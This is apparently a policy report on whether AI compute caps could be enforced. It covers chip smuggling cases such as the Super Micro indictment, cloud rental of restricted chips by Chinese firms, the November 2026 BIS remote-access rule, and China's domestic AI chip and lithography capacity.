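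Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order from Super Micro. Company-1 placed the orders as though it would use the servers itself, and the defendants helped prepare false records to support that claim. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the licence that US law required.

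Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that massive quantities went to China, but its only firm figure for diversion is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China.

The orders grew so large that Super Micro's own compliance staff halted shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, defendants Liaw and Chang worked to get the halts lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

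The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with nonworking replicas of servers for an audit in August 2025. The real servers had already gone to China. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared by unpacking some of the same dummies, loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, attaching them to the dummies, and repacking everything. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

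Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea does not prove the case against either of them. Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day of the charges, it announced that it had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun (Supermicro, 2026).

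Smaller cases show that diverting chips can take little preparation. In Florida, prosecutors allege that the buyer on paper was a real-estate company that had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork appeared valid because the chips were shipped to Singapore or Malaysia, and US exports to those countries did not then need a licence. Prosecutors in Houston describe a warehouse where workers replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a brand that did not exist. A plea deal linked a company called Hao Global to 1,776 H100s that probably reached China.

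In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers that contained Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and alleged that 74 of the servers entered China. If each server held the usual eight chips, those 74 held 592 chips, each faster than an H100.

### Why the checks failed

Smuggling pays well. Epoch AI found that controlled chips resell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler's other costs are small, customs officers would have to seize more than a third of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable at the lower price, and more than half at the higher one.

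CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases. BIS, the agency that enforces the rules, had $55 million a year for export enforcement, and that money has to cover every controlled product, including goods bound for Russia. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026, and CNAS supported the increase.

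A smuggled chip also passes through several companies and countries before it reaches China, and each seller usually knows only the next buyer. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides the route into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, getting them out of port and moving them through a third country. He identifies 11 tactics and argues that officials underestimate smuggling because they overlook how well these tactics work together. In the Super Micro case, false purchase records, a real delivery in Southeast Asia and unmarked boxes each concealed a different part of the route.

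Until recently, the countries along the route had few rules of their own. Malaysia began to require permits for shipments of American AI chips only in 2025, under pressure from Washington, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Its customs officers have since made some large seizures, including 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 that the shipper had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). The October shipment in the Associated Press report was labeled as electrical parts.

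Inspectors mostly arrived after the sale. The Commerce Department's visit to Company-1 came seven months after the spring shipments that prosecutors describe, so even an inspector who recognized the dummies could not have stopped the servers from leaving. A late inspection can still expose a smuggler and help prosecutors trace earlier deals, which deters some people, but it does not bring back the chips.

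Manufacturers could have checked buyers more carefully before selling to them. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in how Nvidia vets its customers (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). But a manufacturer loses revenue whenever it turns away a buyer, and in the Super Micro case, a director of the company was among those accused of getting around its compliance team.

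### Proposed remedies

Harithas proposes that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. Each shipment would carry a digital record from the point of sale, and the shipper would have to tell BIS if the chips did not arrive on time. BIS could then investigate within days instead of months. CNAS similarly proposes that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, and thinks BIS could require this without a new law. Neither measure alone would have exposed Company-1, because it did receive its servers. To expose it, the records would have had to continue until the chips were running at a known site.

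A location check could cover that later period. A computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds of the challenge can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out China. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in another machine.

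Dummy servers could not pass this test because they contain no working chip. But a real chip that stops responding may be broken, disconnected or in China, and the test cannot show which. The test also doesn't disable a smuggled chip unless the manufacturer combines it with a licence that expires.

By December 2025, Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, but smugglers would choose not to. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips and require sellers to report signs of diversion. CNAS argues that BIS could begin without Congress by making regular location checks a condition of export licences. BIS has been able to apply such a condition more widely since November 2026, when it extended licensing to five more countries.

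Nvidia also said on 30 November 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to both Jensen Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Huang was due at a House session on export controls the next day and at a Senate hearing on 3 December. Reporting directly to the board might make it harder for a sales executive to overrule the compliance staff, but it would not help much against a buyer with convincing papers.

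Stricter enforcement is costly for countries along smuggling routes. Malaysia said in November 2026 that it was working with Singapore and the United States against smugglers. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had by then halted about half of the financing for the country's planned data centers. A coalition that wants such countries to enforce its rules may have to compensate them.

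### How the leak compares with a cap

Even the lowest estimate of smuggling into China is enough to break every proposed cap. If one developer gathered 290,000 H100s, it could perform 10^27 operations in about 100 days. With 660,000 it could do two such runs at once in 90 days. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, which makes a run of that size much harder to organize, but the lower caps need only a small part of the total:

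| Cap (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Share of the 660,000 | A case large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.05% | Hao Global: 1,776 chips (plea deal) |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 0.5% | One reseller: 4,800 chips (press reports) |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 5% | Super Micro: up to 141,000 H100-equivalents (indictment) |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 49% | None |

A single fairly ordinary smuggler could therefore break a cap of 10^24 or 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take an operation as ambitious as the one in the Super Micro indictment. No known case is big enough for 10^27, and all the alleged cases together fall slightly short. To hold an outsider below 10^27, a coalition would have to stop the few largest smuggling operations, but it could miss many small ones.

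Seizures make evasion more expensive but don't necessarily prevent it. If an outsider wanted 325 H100s and customs officers seized nine of every ten chips it ordered, it would have to order 3,250. These would cost about $100 million at the 2025 price or $200 million at twice that price, which many governments could afford. But the seizures would give the coalition the early warning that MIRI's plan relies on.

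The same evidence is more favorable to inducement. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. If it would have had a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity without the controls, or about 4.4 million, then the controls deprived China of 3.2 million and smugglers replaced about 20 percent of the loss. In the earlier example with ten states, a state was better off joining the cap if it could replace less than 40 percent of what it had lost. But if China would have had only 12 percent of the world's capacity, smugglers replaced almost half of its loss. Nobody knows which share is closer, and China's own factories add to what it can replace over time.

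### Smaller outsiders and a real treaty

Smaller states outside the cap would have less money and fewer middlemen than China, which would matter most for large-scale smuggling. Enough H100s for a 10^27 FLOP training run would cost about $10 billion at the 2025 price and perhaps $20 billion on the black market, and the purchases would be hard to hide. A lack of money would hardly stop a state from exceeding a cap of 10^24 FLOP, since the chips would cost perhaps $20 million even at double the normal price.

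A small outsider may not need to build its own smuggling network, because it could use those that already serve China. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, which sells corporate data, identified Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said it got the chips from Malaysia. These offers don't prove that any chips were delivered.

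China's membership would change that more than any other measure. Dealers in China now advertise smuggled chips openly because their business is legal there. If China joined a cap, it would have to close that market, and its customs service could share its import records with other members. Inspectors could then notice a gap like the one between the Malaysian and Chinese figures within months. Chinese officials would also have to find the several hundred thousand smuggled chips already in the country, because half of one percent of them would be enough for an outsider to do a 90-day run at 10^25.

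A treaty like the MIRI draft would also have stopped the Super Micro scheme at any of several points, if everyone had followed its rules. Company-1 could have received chips only at a declared site, so a false lease would not have been enough. Inspectors with permanent access would have seen the servers running, and could have discovered within days that they were gone. Anyone moving the servers would have needed prior approval. US inspectors have had none of these powers over a private warehouse in Southeast Asia.

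Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site is technically feasible, because so few factories make them. They think this would hold even if a violation required fewer chips, although theft during transport would become a bigger problem. Older chips are harder to track. Epoch AI's researchers traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15 percent to specific buildings. A register would therefore start with large gaps, and smugglers would have good reason to buy the chips it missed.

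Koopmanschap and Barten leave out commercial and political obstacles, which caused much of the trouble in the cases since 2022. A register can contain false entries, and an inspector can be "friendly", like the auditor Chang allegedly found. Members would do best to use inspectors from more than one country and to rely on checks that require a response from the chip itself. These measures would make it much harder for a company to hide a diversion, but a member government that wanted to help an outsider could still keep inspectors out of its own warehouses. The coalition would then know that something was wrong at that site and would have to decide whether to stop supplying that member.

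## Whether outsiders could rent the computing power they are refused

A company can train a model remotely by sending its code and data to a rented cluster in another country and downloading the finished model. No chips cross a border, so an outsider that cannot buy them may find renting easier than smuggling.

For years, US export rules let outsiders rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated this in 2014, so its later chip controls did not cover rentals.

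In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips, even at a branch in a third country. Chinese companies that wanted to use the best chips abroad therefore had to rent them.

### Chinese companies in foreign data centers

Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese firms the use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Smaller cloud companies in Southeast Asia have built whole clusters for Chinese customers.

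ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, has leased H100s in Malaysia from a company called Aolani Cloud since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes a much larger deal for about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, costing more than $2.5 billion. Nvidia said the export rules allowed such clouds by design. According to The Decoder, Aolani said its customers had no claim to the chips.

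*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes other cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

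The table shows how quickly these clusters could reach two of the proposed caps, assuming that each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s (the ratio for a B200 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*) and achieves 40 percent of its peak speed.

| Customer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 5,750 | 5 days | 17 months |
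| Tencent | 15,000 | 37,500 | 19 hours | 78 days |
| ByteDance | 36,000 | 90,000 | 8 hours | 33 days |

Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adjust a frontier model but far too small to train a new one. Even so, it could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in less than a week. ByteDance's cluster could reach 10^27, the highest of the proposed caps, in about 11 months.

It is hard to tell from outside who is using a data center. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a site in Johor, Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 50 days. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite and drone images, company statements and other evidence, but lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Anyone renting them would be even harder to identify.

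### How much they rent

Cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers, and none would give a share.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of US compute. The lower figure counts rentals reported by journalists or disclosed by companies. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier labs use left 11 million. King then examined Nvidia's remaining customers and arrived at about 9 million available to rent. Chinese companies could reach that number only by renting everything on the market, so King thinks the actual figure is probably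 near 670,000.

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than a third of the 2.8 million they can use. Its analyst assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, added allowances for American, European and other Asian data centers, and multiplied the result to account for undiscovered rentals. A simulation then combined these ranges by drawing from them at random. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor.

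In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino reached the same total of 2.8 million by estimating what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished. But Corvino admits to a good deal of guesswork, and the matching totals are little evidence of how much of that compute is rented.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of long-distance network delays. A reader replied that delays were not a real barrier and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad probably mattered more. The reader seems right about delays for any single cluster, since the heaviest traffic in training is between chips in the same building. Combining a million chips spread over several countries would be much harder.

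Both estimates are at least as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, which weakens the case for inducement. By the earlier rough calculation, smugglers replaced about 20 percent of what China lost to US controls. Adding rented chips raises the share to between 42 and 53 percent, above the 40 percent at which denial stops working in the example with ten states. The comparison is rough because some of the rented clusters opened only in 2026, after the smuggling count ends.

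### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed part of the gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes these changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. BIS decides case by case.
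- A data center that starts serving such companies after it has received its chips needs a licence at that point.
- A data center that was already serving them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, are exempt from this licence requirement.
- Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers.
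- Advanced chips need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.
- Factories that make or package advanced chips have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is a restricted AI chip. This makes it harder for a company in a restricted country to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory produce it.
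- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, and earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries are back.

The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Two days before it took effect, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 B200s. The threshold applies to one data center or to several that operate as one. INF Tech's cluster was more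 than seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster was almost 120 times.

The rule regulates chips and applies to rentals only through them. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about earlier deployments legally contestable. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because selling chips to an American company there is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably rent computing power there too, but prefer third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

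The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over both. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let the agency regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud. BIS would still have to write rules before the act restricted anyone. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as pending in the Senate Banking Committee. Two senators from each party had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The American Action Forum reports that some lawmakers want to put such provisions into the annual defense bill. If nothing passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again, as they did after an earlier version stalled in the Senate.

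### What a provider would have to know

The US threshold limits how much computing power a data center supplies at one time, while a compute cap limits the total that goes into a model. A customer with 700 H100s would be below the threshold, but could pass 10^24 FLOP in six weeks and reach almost 9 × 10^24 in a year. A rule to enforce a cap would have to count hours of use, because reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours whether the customer rents 325 chips for 90 days or 80 for a year.

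To apply such a limit, a provider would have to know who ultimately owns the customer, how much computing the customer has used elsewhere, and what the chips are doing.

Ownership is the easiest of these to hide. An outsider can rent through a shell company in a member state and use a virtual private network to hide where its engineers are. Providers can be opaque too. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani operates under a Cayman Islands holding structure and that it's unclear who is funding the new cluster. The provider also loses revenue if it turns the customer away, like the chip sellers in the smuggling cases. Tan expects most of the checking to fall on providers, because BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on hardware.

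Providers know even less about what a customer rents from their competitors. An outsider could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days by renting just under the US threshold at each of 43 separate data centers, and no single provider would see more than a small part of the run. Connecting so many sites would slow the training. Reaching 10^27 would take about 430 data centers, but one would be enough to reach a cap of 10^24.

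Providers could report their customers to a government agency, which could then add up each customer's use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that Washington require identity checks, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such a scheme. Central reporting would catch an outsider that used the same name everywhere, but if it used a different shell company at each site, the agency would have to discover that the companies had a common owner.

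A provider would find it hardest to judge what the chips are doing. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, partly for privacy, although Tan says they have the technical ability. The exemption for recommender systems makes such monitoring necessary, because ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and could otherwise move exempt chips to training a language model. Traffic between the chips might not reveal this, because companies train recommender systems too.

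Tan suggests auditing only customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power, and reserving close licence review for clusters big enough to train frontier models. That could work for a cap of 10^27, since few providers have 325,000 H100s to spare. King attributes about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing capacity to cloud providers headquartered in the United States, so one government could oversee most of it. A cap of 10^24 would require checks on small providers everywhere, and on universities and companies that rent out a few hundred spare chips.

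### Renting under supervision

The MIRI draft would avoid some of these problems by having inspectors check the computing itself. A shell company gains little from a false name if inspectors can recognize forbidden training whoever the customer is. Splitting a training run would also be harder, because each part above the monitoring threshold needs approval. Inspectors would have to combine records from different sites, and legitimate customers would have to trust the inspectors not to leak business secrets.

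Supervision also lets the coalition see what outsiders are doing. Tan similarly argues for letting Chinese companies keep using American clouds, because US intelligence agencies may be able to learn about the companies' models there. An outsider that can rent chips for its hospitals and banks has less reason to smuggle them.

The easier it is for outsiders to rent computing power, the less they lose by staying out of the coalition. If the coalition mainly wanted new members, it would have to ration rentals or charge outsiders more, which would push some of them back toward smugglers.

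None of this works in a country that refuses inspectors. If Malaysia, which has the Johor site, stayed outside the cap, it could rent chips to other outsiders without supervision. The coalition could refuse it new chips, but the 584,000 H100-equivalents already there would keep working for years. Recruiting countries with large data centers would therefore be more urgent than recruiting countries that only use them.

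### Cutting off a customer

A provider can end a rental at once because it still controls the chips, whereas a supplier usually cannot shut off a smuggled chip because it runs in a building that the customer controls.

The threat of cutting off rented computing power gives suppliers strong leverage. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists foreign clouds among the supplies China needs to field a competitive AI industry. Tan warns that Washington can use the threat only once, because Chinese companies would then speed up their work on alternatives. A coalition could avoid that by closing only the accounts of customers that broke the cap and letting others in the same country keep renting. A general cut-off would be harder, because many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years and providers have relied on those contracts to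 borrow and build.

A customer that loses access keeps whatever it has downloaded, including finished models, training data and code, and its engineers keep what they have learned. Even an unfinished model is useful, because developers save copies throughout training and can resume from the latest one. If an outsider rented 32,500 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP and the provider closed the account after 80 days, the outsider could take the latest copy and finish the run in another 90 days on about 3,600 H100s of its own.

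The coalition would therefore have to detect a forbidden run early, and could not give customers much notice. The 90 days that BIS allowed existing providers would be long enough for a 10^26 run on either Tencent's or ByteDance's reported cluster. A treaty could prevent this by requiring providers to suspend outsiders' large training runs on the day it took effect, and to let them resume only under inspection.

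## Whether an excluded state could make its own chips

A state that cannot buy, smuggle or rent enough AI chips can try to make them. To do this alone, it would need replacements for five things that almost every country gets from abroad:

- **Design:** engineers who can lay out a processor with billions of transistors, and software that lets developers use it.
- **Factories:** plants that can make the processor, whose bare piece of silicon engineers call a die.
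- **Toolmaking:** lithography machines to print the circuits, and other machines to etch, coat and inspect the silicon.
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM):** stacks of memory dies that supply the processor with data.
- **Packaging:** plants that join processor and memory closely enough to work as one chip.

China is the only state under chip controls with a large chip industry of its own, so it is the best test. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line. SMIC, the country's main contract manufacturer, makes most of the processors, and CXMT is the largest Chinese memory maker.

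### How controls on chipmaking tools work

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers, while the best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometers and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

A plant without EUV can still make advanced chips by splitting one layer of the pattern into several DUV exposures. Each exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so the plant makes fewer wafers and ruins more of them. SMIC makes Huawei's processors this way. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. It expects SMIC to advance only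 slightly before 2030.

No company has ever sold an EUV machine to China, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales in 2018. The broad chip controls came four years later. DUV machines are harder to control because the same machine can print ordinary car chips or AI processors, so a licensing agency has to judge which the buyer will make.

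Spare parts and servicing matter as much as new machines, because withholding them reduces what a country's existing plants can make, while withholding new machines limits how fast its industry can grow. Feith (2026) complains in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment, along with components and servicing, from Dutch and Japanese suppliers and from American firms that export from plants abroad.

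Packaging tools are even easier to obtain. Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's coarser circuits by stacking one processor die on another, starting with a phone chip in 2026 and extending to its AI chips in 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the layers need no export licence. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of one such machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. If a coalition controlled only the tools for the hardest step, outsiders could still use tools for the other steps to work around that control.

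### What China made in 2025 and 2026

Feith quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is Nvidia's best chip of 2025. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives its speed as 2,500 trillion operations per second, about 2.5 times that of an H100. Huawei's output would then be 157,000 to 404,000 H100-equivalents, and American output 17.4 million.

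Epoch AI's estimates are higher. It thinks Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, or roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents if most were the stronger 910C model. For 2026 it expects 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than twice IFP's upper figure, but less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia.

Most of the difference comes from memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) bases its forecast on how many processor dies and HBM stacks China can make at home, whereas Epoch AI also counts chips that use foreign or slower memory. The last column here applies Epoch AI's conversion method to its forecast for each model:

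| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Model | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM come to only 120,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below IFP's range. The two estimates therefore differ more over what Huawei can put into its chips besides Chinese HBM than over what Chinese industry can produce.

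Earlier forecasts of Huawei's chip production were too low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. *China's AI Chip Deficit* also assumed 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent, because Nvidia was growing faster.

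These figures also leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors. In its count of all Chinese-made AI chips to date, ChinaTalk attributes about 700,000 of 904,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei. Most of the rest came from Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu.

News from 2026 mostly supports the forecast of rapid growth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a target of about 750,000 950PRs, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Huawei's AI chip revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Ma (2026), writing for Chinese state media in *China's chip push gains momentum*, reports that in September Huawei brought its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

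But memory remained scarce. Chinese companies raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months as memory costs climbed, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high, or some of those chips may contain foreign memory.

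### Memory, defects and front companies

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on how fast Chinese companies can expand HBM production. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's output to grow from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

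SMIC also loses many processors to defects. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of its dies work, against 90 percent at TSMC for the same generation of process. Large dies suffer most because each one covers more places where a defect can fall. If defects are scattered evenly, the share of good dies is:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per square millimeter × area of the die)

In Epoch AI's example, a plant that gets 70 percent good dies when making a 137-square-millimeter phone chip would get only 12 percent when making an 800-square-millimeter AI chip. At the same defect rate, it would get 18 percent at 665 square millimeters, the size of each die in Huawei's 910C, and 35 percent at 400 square millimeters, the size in the newer 950. Huawei probably chose the smaller die for this reason, even though it makes the chip less powerful.

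Much of Huawei's earlier output relied on foreign-made components. A teardown of the 910C found a processor from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei front companies despite the controls. Officially, TSMC was making them for Sophgo, a Chinese firm. TSMC halted the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities after the dies turned out to match Huawei's.

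Each 910C contains two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China through 2025. A coalition would have to check who orders chips from its members' factories as carefully as it checks who buys them from Nvidia.

### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) describes a team of former ASML engineers who worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. China obtained those parts on secondary markets, according to NewsX. Asia Times reports that the prototype was finished in early 2025 and fills nearly a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government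 wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

A first working chip would still be a long way from mass production. The hardest part is the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss and which China has struggled to copy. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV technology (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, promised a commercial EUV light source within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the light source's reported performance fell far short of what a chip plant needs, and that experts doubted China could build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University,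 suspected that China was publicizing such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls were pointless.

Chinese DUV machines are closer to regular use. A Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion machines to chip plants for testing in July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130.

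Even Chinese DUV machines may need foreign parts. SMIC is testing one that reportedly has Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Huawei now invests in the companies that supply such machines and persuades plants to try them. Previously, China had many scattered suppliers but nobody with the money and influence to make a plant rely on an unproven tool.

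### Whether denial caused the effort

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. The central government set up a chip investment fund in 2014 and a year later published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with targets for domestic components. In its 2017 AI plan, the government named hardware as a weakness. Feith points out that China also came to lead in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable export controls.

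But 2022 is a poor dividing line, because the United States had begun denying China technology earlier. NewsX describes the EUV prototype as the culmination of a six-year government program, so the program would have begun around 2019. By then the United States was already trying to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, though it had not yet imposed the broad chip controls. The program could be a response to that earlier pressure.

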